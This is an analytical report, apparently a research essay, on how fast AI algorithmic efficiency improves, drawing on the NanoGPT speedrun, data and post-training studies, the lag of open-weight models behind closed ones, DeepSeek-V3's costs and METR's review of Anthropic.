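Only better core methods and better data reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year. But Byrnes says that he did not check the factors closely. He chose them to show that his tally could fit the total, and a different split would fit just as well.

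In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study, examined an earlier replication by Karpathy, who matched GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about 10× of the saving to cheaper hardware, 3× to data and how the model used it, and a little over 2× to faster use of the chips. His hardware figure is probably too high because it relies on Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100, which at 16-bit precision assumes a shortcut that ordinary training does not use. Halving that speed gives a hardware figure of about 5.5×, close to Byrnes's 6×, and leaves more of the saving attributable to software.

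Some of the gain from data in that comparison came from less repetition rather than better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy trained his version on each passage roughly once. OpenAI could have saved compute in 2019 just by collecting more text of the same kind.

### The NanoGPT speed contest

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. The contest holds the data fixed, so it isolates core methods much better. Contestants try to set the record for training a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) analyzed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

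The speedup over those 22 months works out to about 6.5× a year, faster than Amodei's rate. But the contestants started with a design much like GPT-2's from 2019 and could use everything researchers had published since. The gain is about 1.6× a year when spread over the seven years from 2019. Gundlach's figure for the fall in operations is almost the same, at 1.61× a year, because nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips accounted for a factor of only about 1.1 in the total speedup.

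METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from:

- Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software supplied 6.7× of the speedup.
- Techniques that contestants had substantially adapted supplied 3.0×.
- Ideas invented in the contest supplied 1.6×.

The contest's own inventions therefore added about 1.3× a year. They include Muon, which developers later used in two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The largest gains came from combining things people already knew. METR rates most of the records as shallow or moderate, meaning they took tuning, a new software library or ordinary expertise. Those records account for about 21× of the 31×.

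Contestants found a saving of about 30× with the data held fixed, but Byrnes's tally allows less than 10× for core methods since 2018, and only 5× in the case of nanochat. The contest also suggests that the ablation study missed something. The inventions in that study should give a saving of 2.85× between 2019 and 2023 at this scale, while the contest's average rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach thinks he and his colleagues probably did miss some inventions from those years. However, the 6.77× figure depends on progress having been steady since 2019, and the contest has no records from before 2024.

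Some of the 30× gain may also be of little use elsewhere. Contestants can tune every setting to one small model and one target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger sizes. When people applied the improvements to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were slightly smaller. This is some evidence that the improvements carry over to larger models, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger still.

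According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, which a list of records leaves out. The total speedup had reached 33× by then, so at that rate the whole contest took roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of work for one person. If contestants found this much with so little work, companies with hundreds of researchers could well know techniques that no public tally includes.

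Further gains may be getting harder to find. In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had two AI agents work on the part of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best result cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. But people later brought the record down to 2,600 steps, according to an update from the company, so the agents had not reached the limit.

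## How much do better data and post-training add?

Better data and post-training probably multiply the yearly gain from core methods by 2 to 4. That would explain most of the gap between the low outside estimates of core progress and the developers' broader claims. The 2-to-4 range is rough because the data experiments used small models and most post-training studies measured one technique at a time.

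Developers now spend heavily on both data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings (such as copies of websites) where a model can practice tasks.

### Why the usual estimates miss these gains

The 2024 estimate of about 3× a year used perplexity, which hardly reflects post-training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes writes that better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical use but not perplexity.

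Estimates based on benchmarks capture more of the gain, but they usually lack figures for post-training compute. The models with the most post-training often have no public compute figures, so these estimates leave them out. Epoch AI thinks no existing estimate fully captures post-training.

Leaving out post-training compute used to make little difference. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased this kind of compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A tenfold increase would bring R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute to 37.5% of its pre-training compute, which is too much to leave out.

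*RL environments and RL for science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If so, plotting these models' scores against pre-training compute is misleading, because the large gains will appear to have required no additional compute.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

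Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. He writes that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, have nearly identical architectures and training setups, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which are small but trained on carefully made text, and two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, whose revenues he puts at about $1 billion each.

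Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence and calls the essay "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text, which takes more compute. Millidge also acknowledges some important inventions, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and thinks true algorithmic progress has recently begun to contribute more.

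Controlled experiments support part of his case. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers trained more than 500 models on different selections of web text, using between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. Their own method ranks web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and keeps the top 10%. Models trained on the unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same average score as models trained on this selection. That saving is about 2.5 times the largest one Gundlach and colleagues found when they replaced single components of a small transformer.

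The choice between existing datasets also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Their average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with Nvidia's own dataset, 57.0 with a second and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, the dataset nanochat uses. The 6.9-point spread was larger than the gain from the architecture change the paper studied.

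The 4.7× saving is a total over several years, though. If developers took about six years to get from lightly filtered web text to data this good, data selection contributed 1.3× a year, the same rate as in Byrnes's breakdown for nanochat. Recent progress may be faster. Apple's method needed 1.8 to 2.5 times less compute than a leading filter published a year earlier. A newer selection method, in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), saved 1.3× to 2.4× on average, depending on the method it was compared with.

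These savings may shrink in larger models. The Apple team found that keeping only the top 3% of text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, while keeping the top 30% was better at 10²³ FLOP. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes data that lets a model reach higher final performance from data that only gets it to the same performance sooner. If a dataset only speeds up learning, its advantage in a short experiment disappears once the models being compared have trained for long enough.

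Headline figures can also combine the effect of better data with other differences. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found that better data alone raised average scores by 11.7 points at equal compute. The paper also claims that its models used up to 150 times less training compute than other developers' heavily post-trained models, but those models differ in more than their data.

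Some readers took the tally of known inventions as evidence against Millidge. One commenter on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2026) noted that inventions explain all but a factor of about 3 of the estimated saving, which seems to leave little for better data to explain. But the tally and the estimate both measure text prediction, which probably benefits little from better data. A coauthor of the tally agreed that it is weak evidence about broader improvements in capability.

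Data has therefore probably contributed at least as much as core methods in recent years, but the claim that it contributed most of the progress remains unproven. Millidge proposes a good test: train a 2022 design and a 2025 design separately on 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute for each run. The experiments above vary either the data or the architecture, but not both.

### How much compute is post-training worth?

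In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues expressed the gain from a post-training technique as how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to improve by the same amount. They called this factor the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) estimates how much extra training compute would match the improvement from a post-training technique, using data from other papers rather than new experiments. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute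 at least 20-fold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | Over 26× on one mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
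| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI estimates that a single technique typically improves performance as much as a 5× to 30× increase in training compute would. Most of the figures are lower bounds, so the true gains may be larger, but many apply only to one kind of task. Some of the techniques also make every answer far more expensive to produce, which a measure of training compute doesn't count.

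Reasoning models brought a broader gain. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. From this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on the GPQA Diamond science questions. They treated o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training added. Across other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks, the estimated gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

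Only part of that 10× comes from training, and the rest comes from thinking longer. Ho and Berg could separate the two effects because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally, which means roughly 3× each, since the gains multiply. Thinking longer was expensive because it made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. About 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

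Researchers have since found ways to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but their figures measure different things. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of a model sees a verified solution and guides another copy that sees only the question. This used 4 to 8 times fewer tokens than a standard method on mathematics, but it requires verified solutions. A method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matched competing methods with fewer attempts per problem, though the comparison omits the extra compute used to score every step. *ReFlow* (2026) raised training speed by up to 2.06× on the same chips, mostly through better scheduling, so this gain counts as better FLOP utilization.

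A single multiplier may not even exist for some improvements. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods of reinforcement learning and fitted this curve to each:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after compute C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Halving M without changing R₀, A or B is a 2× compute multiplier. But one fix that made certain calculations more precise raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method could not reach 0.55 with any amount of compute, so no finite multiplier describes the improvement at that level.

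The same fix made little difference once the researchers had combined it with their other improvements, another sign that separate gains overlap. Gains from pre-training and post-training are also hard to separate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models how pre-training compute affects later gains from reinforcement learning. In a related result, Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model outperformed a smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

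### A 10× gain is not 10× a year

Suppose pre-training methods improve 3× a year, and in the first year developers also discover reasoning training, which is worth 10× once.

| Period | Total efficiency gain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 30× | 30× |
| First three years | 270× | 6.5× |
| First five years | 2,430× | 4.8× |

Extrapolating from the first year alone would predict a 27,000-fold gain after three years, which is 100 times too high. The average annual gain keeps falling toward 3× unless developers make another discovery of the same size. They would need a new 10× gain about every 25 months to sustain the 3× a year that Anthropic informally assumed for post-training.

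The switch to reasoning models may have produced a jump of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time these models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check than mathematics or programming.

Some of the early improvement also came from using more compute for reinforcement learning, which had started from almost nothing. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can reasoning models scale* that if this compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon make up most of training compute, and its growth would then have to slow to about 4× a year. Further gains may also require much more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more thinking when a model is used takes about 10,000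 times more reinforcement learning compute.

### Who pays for the teacher?

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, learned from Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. By the usual count, that is a 33-fold efficiency gain.

But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training both took 103, and DistilBERT was slightly worse. Distillation saves training compute only when the larger model already exists or serves several purposes. A company that trained one BERT and ten small models like DistilBERT would use 130 units, or 13 per small model. That is 7.7× less than training BERT, compared with 33× less if BERT's own training is left out.

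Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a newer technique in which a small model makes its own attempts and a stronger one grades every token. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model trained this way reached 70% on a mathematics contest with 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This tenfold saving also depends on having a stronger model to learn from.

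Synthetic data hides compute in a similar way. Nvidia's dataset, which did best in the three-way comparison, comes from a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a language model produced 1.9 trillion by rewriting documents. The training budgets of the compared models don't include the compute used for that rewriting.

A catch-up rate can reasonably leave out the larger model's compute, but a frontier rate should include it. The two rates are hard to separate because frontier models may also be distilled. Ho thinks, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from the much larger GPT-4.5. He is unsure that data and distillation explain the high estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

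### Does tuning to benchmarks inflate the figures?

The Apple experiment shows how this could happen. At its largest scale, the model trained on text resembling the ten benchmarks scored 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for the model trained with the older filter. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored lower, at 44.2 compared with 46.3. Testing on only the first ten would have shown progress and missed the decline on the others. Leaked test questions don't explain the gain, because removing text that overlapped with them barely changed the scores.

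But when they chose text to resemble the 39 varied benchmarks, the model did about as well as one trained on the older filter's data, or slightly better, on the ten benchmarks they had not targeted. Tuning to many different tasks seems to do much less harm than tuning to a few. The image-model study also found gains on tasks that its data did not target. Ho thinks benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. That fits the small difference the *Rosetta Stone* paper found between benchmarks that developers advertise and those they don't.

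Tuning probably inflates estimates by a large factor when they use one or two popular tests, and by much less when they combine dozens. If a benchmark closely resembles work that people want done, improving on it is also real progress, even if narrow.

### Do data gains count as algorithmic?

Millidge wants forecasters to track compute, algorithms and data separately, partly because data gains can be expensive. A company that pays experts to write examples replaces some computation with human labor, and it must pay again for the next skill. He finds it plausible that spending on such data is growing as fast as spending on compute, though he has no figures to show it. If it is, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from rising spending on data.

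A commenter on his essay replied, "Yep. Still counts though." Many data improvements are inventions in the ordinary sense. Apple's filter is an algorithm, and so is a procedure for generating and checking synthetic problems. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it is useless without suitable problems, which had little value until the method worked. It makes sense to count data improvements when estimating how much less compute a capability needs, but not when measuring how quickly researchers discover better designs.

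### How much of the gap this covers

The table gives a rough total based on the figures above. Its rates for core progress come from Byrnes's tally (1.3× a year) and the NanoGPT contest (1.6×). The post-training estimate assumes that a gain as large as the one from reasoning training arrives every three years. The low figure includes only the half of that gain that came from training, and the high figure includes all of it.

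| Source of progress | Low, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core methods | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Better data | 1.3× | 2× |
| Post-training | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| Core methods and data | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| All three | 2.5× | 7× |

Amodei treated reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, so his 4× should be compared with the row for core methods and data. Removing the long-run hardware gain from his figure leaves 3.1×, which is about the high end of that row. Better data can therefore explain his claim, but only if he included both data and hardware and both sources of progress are near the top of their ranges.

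With post-training included, the high end of 7× is close to the 8.4× implied by Anthropic's 2024 policy and to Ho's guess of 10×. The low end of 2.5× leaves a factor of 3 to 4 unexplained. The calculation assumes the gains multiply in full, which probably makes the result too high. But none of these experiments tested the expert-written data that companies buy and keep private, which could have a larger effect than filtering web pages.

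The catch-up estimates of 16× to 20× a year exceed even the high end by a factor of 2 to 3. Distillation could account for that difference for developers who are catching up.

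## Could unpublished techniques explain faster progress inside the companies?

Frontier companies almost certainly know useful techniques that they have not published. These techniques make their methods better than the public ones, but the companies progress faster each year only if their lead keeps growing. Since 2023, the best open-weight models have mostly stayed three to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A large difference in rates of progress lasting several years is therefore unlikely, though the gap appears to have widened on some tests since early 2025.

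### A lead in methods is different from a faster rate

Let P be the efficiency of the best public methods. Let L be a company's lead factor, meaning how many times less training compute it needs than someone using public methods to get the same result. The company's own efficiency, I, is then:

I = P × L

The yearly growth factor of a company's internal efficiency is the growth factor of public efficiency multiplied by the growth factor of the company's lead, meaning the ratio of its efficiency to the public level. If the lead is constant, it has no effect on the rate of progress. For example, a company that is always twice as efficient as everyone else improves at the public rate.

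If public methods improve m-fold a year and will take T months to reach the company's current level, the company's lead factor is L = m^(T/12). At 3× a year, an eight-month lead gives a factor of 3^(8/12), or about 2×.

Unpublished techniques also leak out. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes how researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If every technique became public eight months after a company found it, public methods would stay eight months behind the company's but improve at the same rate, whether that was 3× or 10× a year. The company could improve faster only if the delay kept getting longer.

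The table shows what different rates of progress inside a company would require if public methods improve 3× a year and the company starts with no lead.

| Rate inside the company | Growth of its lead per year | Lead after three years | Extra time public methods fall behind each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | 1× | None |
| 4× | 1.3× | 2.4× | 2.5 months |
| 6× | 2× | 8× | 4.6 months |
| 10× | 3.3× | 37× | 6.3 months |

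At 10× a year, the company matches a year of public progress in 5.7 months, so public methods fall another 6.3 months behind every year.

Outsiders see the companies' finished models rather than their methods, and models also improve because developers use more compute. Suppose open and closed developers both increase training compute 4× a year. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year inside the companies and 3× among open developers, effective compute grows 40× a year for the companies and 12× for open developers. Open models would then fall behind by about four more months each year. If the companies' algorithmic progress were 4× a year instead, the lag would grow by only about one month a year and would be very hard to detect.

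### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It put the lag at four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the 2026 lag is six months.

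The midpoints of those two periods are almost two years apart. If the rate inside the companies were 10×, the lag should have grown by about seven months in that time. The observed increase of one month corresponds to a rate of about 3.4×.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. In *How far behind are open models?*, the team behind the WeirdML benchmark compared results on 17 tests. They recorded when a closed model first reached each of a series of scores and how long an open model took to match it. They found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train for.

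The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a similar difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model roughly matched American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it about eight months behind on a set that included private tests. DeepSeek's own paper gives a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

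The private tests may somewhat exaggerate how far open models lag. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower scores. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests.

Results from later in 2026 fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares cybersecurity skills. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

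| Source | Date of measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
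| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |

### Is the lag growing?

*How far behind are open models?* also provides the best evidence for a growing lag. On both public and private tests, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. R1 reached several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview did. If that lag was typical of the time, and the lag on private tests had grown to eight to ten months by about May 2026, the companies' methods would have been improving by roughly 6× to 12× a year, on the same assumptions as before.

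But measuring from the lowest point exaggerates the trend, and January 2025 was unusual because reasoning training was still cheap enough for several companies to do it well. Amodei expected that to end soon as spending on it rose. The lag may therefore have grown because closed developers had more compute to spend, without their methods becoming any more secret.

Other comparisons don't show the gap between open and closed models widening. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed models of each period. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning models, but only 4.8 to 6 months to match the models that began the current period of AI agents. The researchers chose models and benchmarks partly by taste, and they preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though the open model Kimi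 K3 scored higher.

Raschka found no steady trend in open models' lag at release. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1 in January 2025, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

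These comparisons use release dates, so they miss models that companies have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If this delay is constant, the companies are further ahead than release dates suggest, but their progress is no faster. However, outsiders would not see a growing stock of better private models, and Anthropic redacted most of the internal evidence that METR found most informative in assessing the company's rate of progress.

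### Could compute or distillation hide a growing lead?

Open models could stay a steady distance behind in capability while falling further behind in methods, if their developers were making up the difference in some other way. They are not doing so with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. The gap in training compute has also grown somewhat, which by itself should have made open models fall further behind in capability.

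Distillation, or training on the outputs of frontier models, could hide a larger lead. Epoch AI guesses that it lets developers use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A lead that grew 3.3× a year would reach about 11× in two years, so distillation could hide it for up to about two years, unless distillation also kept becoming more effective. This is a reason to doubt that the companies' rate of progress has been much faster since 2023, but it does not rule out a difference that began in 2025.

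A more direct test is to compare the compute behind models with similar scores. If closed developers had much better methods, an open developer would need much more compute to match them. In Epoch AI's data, the opposite is true:

| Closed model | Open model with a similar score | Time between releases | Compute used by the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 3 months | 8× less |
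| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 6 months | 11× less |

Even if methods improve 10× a year, they improve only about 3× in six months. These figures imply that the open developers' methods were at least as efficient as the closed companies', though this probably overstates the open developers' efficiency. Distillation and tuning to public benchmarks would both help open models, and GPT-5's compute figure is speculative. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with a secret lead of 37×. The same data has no compute figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with those models.

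Mertens and colleagues estimated each developer's efficiency advantage directly. Their results for 809 models imply that OpenAI got about 10× as much from its compute as small developers did. The figure was 9× for Anthropic, 7× for Alibaba's Qwen team and 2.3× for DeepSeek. OpenAI's lead was therefore about 1.5× over Qwen and 4.6× over DeepSeek.

These numbers are very uncertain, and the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are statistically compatible with no advantage over small developers. When the researchers used only the 61 larger models from major developers, OpenAI's implied lead over Qwen was 24×. Microsoft and Nvidia had the largest advantages in the full sample, at about 60×, so a company with a high efficiency score does not necessarily have the best frontier model. The researchers also assumed that each developer's advantage stays constant, so the study cannot show whether any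 lead is growing.

Research by Mertens and colleagues suggests that secret methods matter less at the frontier than compute does. They attribute 80% to 90% of the top models' performance to compute. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period they studied, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Differences between Meta's and OpenAI's methods contributed about a tenth as much to the improvement as the extra compute did.

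### DeepSeek-V3: a case with published methods

DeepSeek published both the methods and the training cost of its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which makes it a useful check on how far ahead the closed companies were. The main techniques were:

| Technique | How it works | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | Uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token | Fewer operations |
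| A new way to share work among experts | Makes overloaded experts less likely to receive tokens, without the usual penalty during training | Better results from the same operations |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict further ahead than the next token | Better results from the same operations |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what the model stores about earlier text | Less memory when people use the model |
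| 8-bit arithmetic | Uses less precise numbers for much of the calculation | Faster operations and less memory |
| DualPipe | Lets chips calculate while they exchange data | Less idle time |

Only the first three improve what a developer gets from each training operation. The last two lower the cost of training but not the amount of compute it uses.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. That total excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, and of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

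Amodei considered it on trend for V3 to cost 8 times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including a 2× allowance for V3's lower quality, but he said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. Halving this for the difference in quality leaves an efficiency gain of 1.8× to 4.5×. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote, so the yearly rate could be anywhere from 1.8× to 7.4×. DeepSeek considered V3 comparable to Sonnet, and without the quality allowance the rate could be as high as 19×. The case is therefore consistent with Amodei's 4×, but also with most other published estimates.

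The comparison with DeepSeek is more useful for estimating the size of Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic's methods improved at 10× a year after it trained Sonnet. By the time of V3, they would have been 5.6 to 10 times as efficient as Sonnet's, compared with 1.8 to 4.5 times for DeepSeek's. Anthropic's lead would have been between 1.2× and 5.6×. Amodei thought his 2× allowance was generous to DeepSeek. Doubling it would double the lead, to 11× at most, which is still well below 37×.

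V3 may also have benefited from closed models. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models, and accepted DeepSeek's account of the training for the sake of argument. If the reports were true, part of the saving came from this distillation. Amodei also expected American companies to use any of DeepSeek's methods that they had not already found, so some of the progress inside closed companies would come from public research.

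### Gopher's tenfold advantage

An older example appears to show a much larger lead. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay about algorithmic progress compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had divided compute between model size and training text in the older, less efficient way.

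The commenter found no technique in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained the difference, and thought the other two groups had made no simple mistakes. On this view, DeepMind's advantage came from many unpublished details of training.

Byrnes thinks data is at least as good an explanation. Gopher's training collection had about 2.1 terabytes of text from books, some 20 times as much as the other two families' collection, and far more news. Better-tuned training settings could also explain the result, but Byrnes leans towards data because Gopher was the oldest of the three. A private collection of books is still an unpublished advantage, and it counts towards algorithmic progress in the broad sense. But the gain is one-time, and would raise the yearly rate of progress only if the company kept finding similar improvements.

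The comparison is also a poor measure of how far the public was behind. If public methods had improved 3× a year between 2021 and 2023, DeepMind's lead in 2021 would have been 90×, or more than four years of public progress. No measured lag since then has been nearly that long. Probably either Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were well behind the best public methods, or HellaSwag happened to favor models trained on Gopher's text. Training all three designs on the same text would help settle the question.

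### What happens when closed models are missing from the data?

Outside estimates often leave out closed models because their compute is unknown. This can make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low, depending on which models are missing.

Suppose the first recorded model to reach a certain score used 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025, and an open model reached it with 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. The compute needed appears to have fallen 10×. If an unrecorded closed model reached the score in January 2025 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true fall was only 3×. If the unrecorded model was instead a small closed one that reached the score in January 2026 with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true fall was about 33×.

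Scher's estimate of catch-up progress may be too high because it leaves out a closed model, OpenAI's o1. His steepest line begins with Grok 3, but o1 had reached a similar level earlier, plausibly with less compute. Scher acknowledged that including o1 could make the line less steep. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, however, expected missing closed models to make the estimates too low in most cases.

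A related problem is that fitted equations usually assume all developers have equally good methods. Suppose every developer improves 3× a year and closed companies are always 4× ahead. The true gain over three years is then 27×.

| Models in the data | Measured gain over three years | Measured rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open throughout | 27× | 3× |
| Closed at first, open later | 6.8× | 1.9× |
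| Open at first, closed later | 108× | 4.8× |

The middle row shows what would happen if companies gradually stopped publishing their compute figures. Filling the gaps with guesses is also risky. Mertens and colleagues used third-party estimates for 16 models, mostly large closed ones. When they repeated the analysis without them, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier.

A dataset of only open models gives the correct rate of algorithmic progress for all developers if the closed companies' lead is constant. If that lead is growing, the rate is correct only for open developers. The dataset can't be used to tell which is the case.

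## What did an outside evaluator find when it was let inside a developer?

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. This main finding is a ratio of two speeds, so it doesn't show how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

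### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

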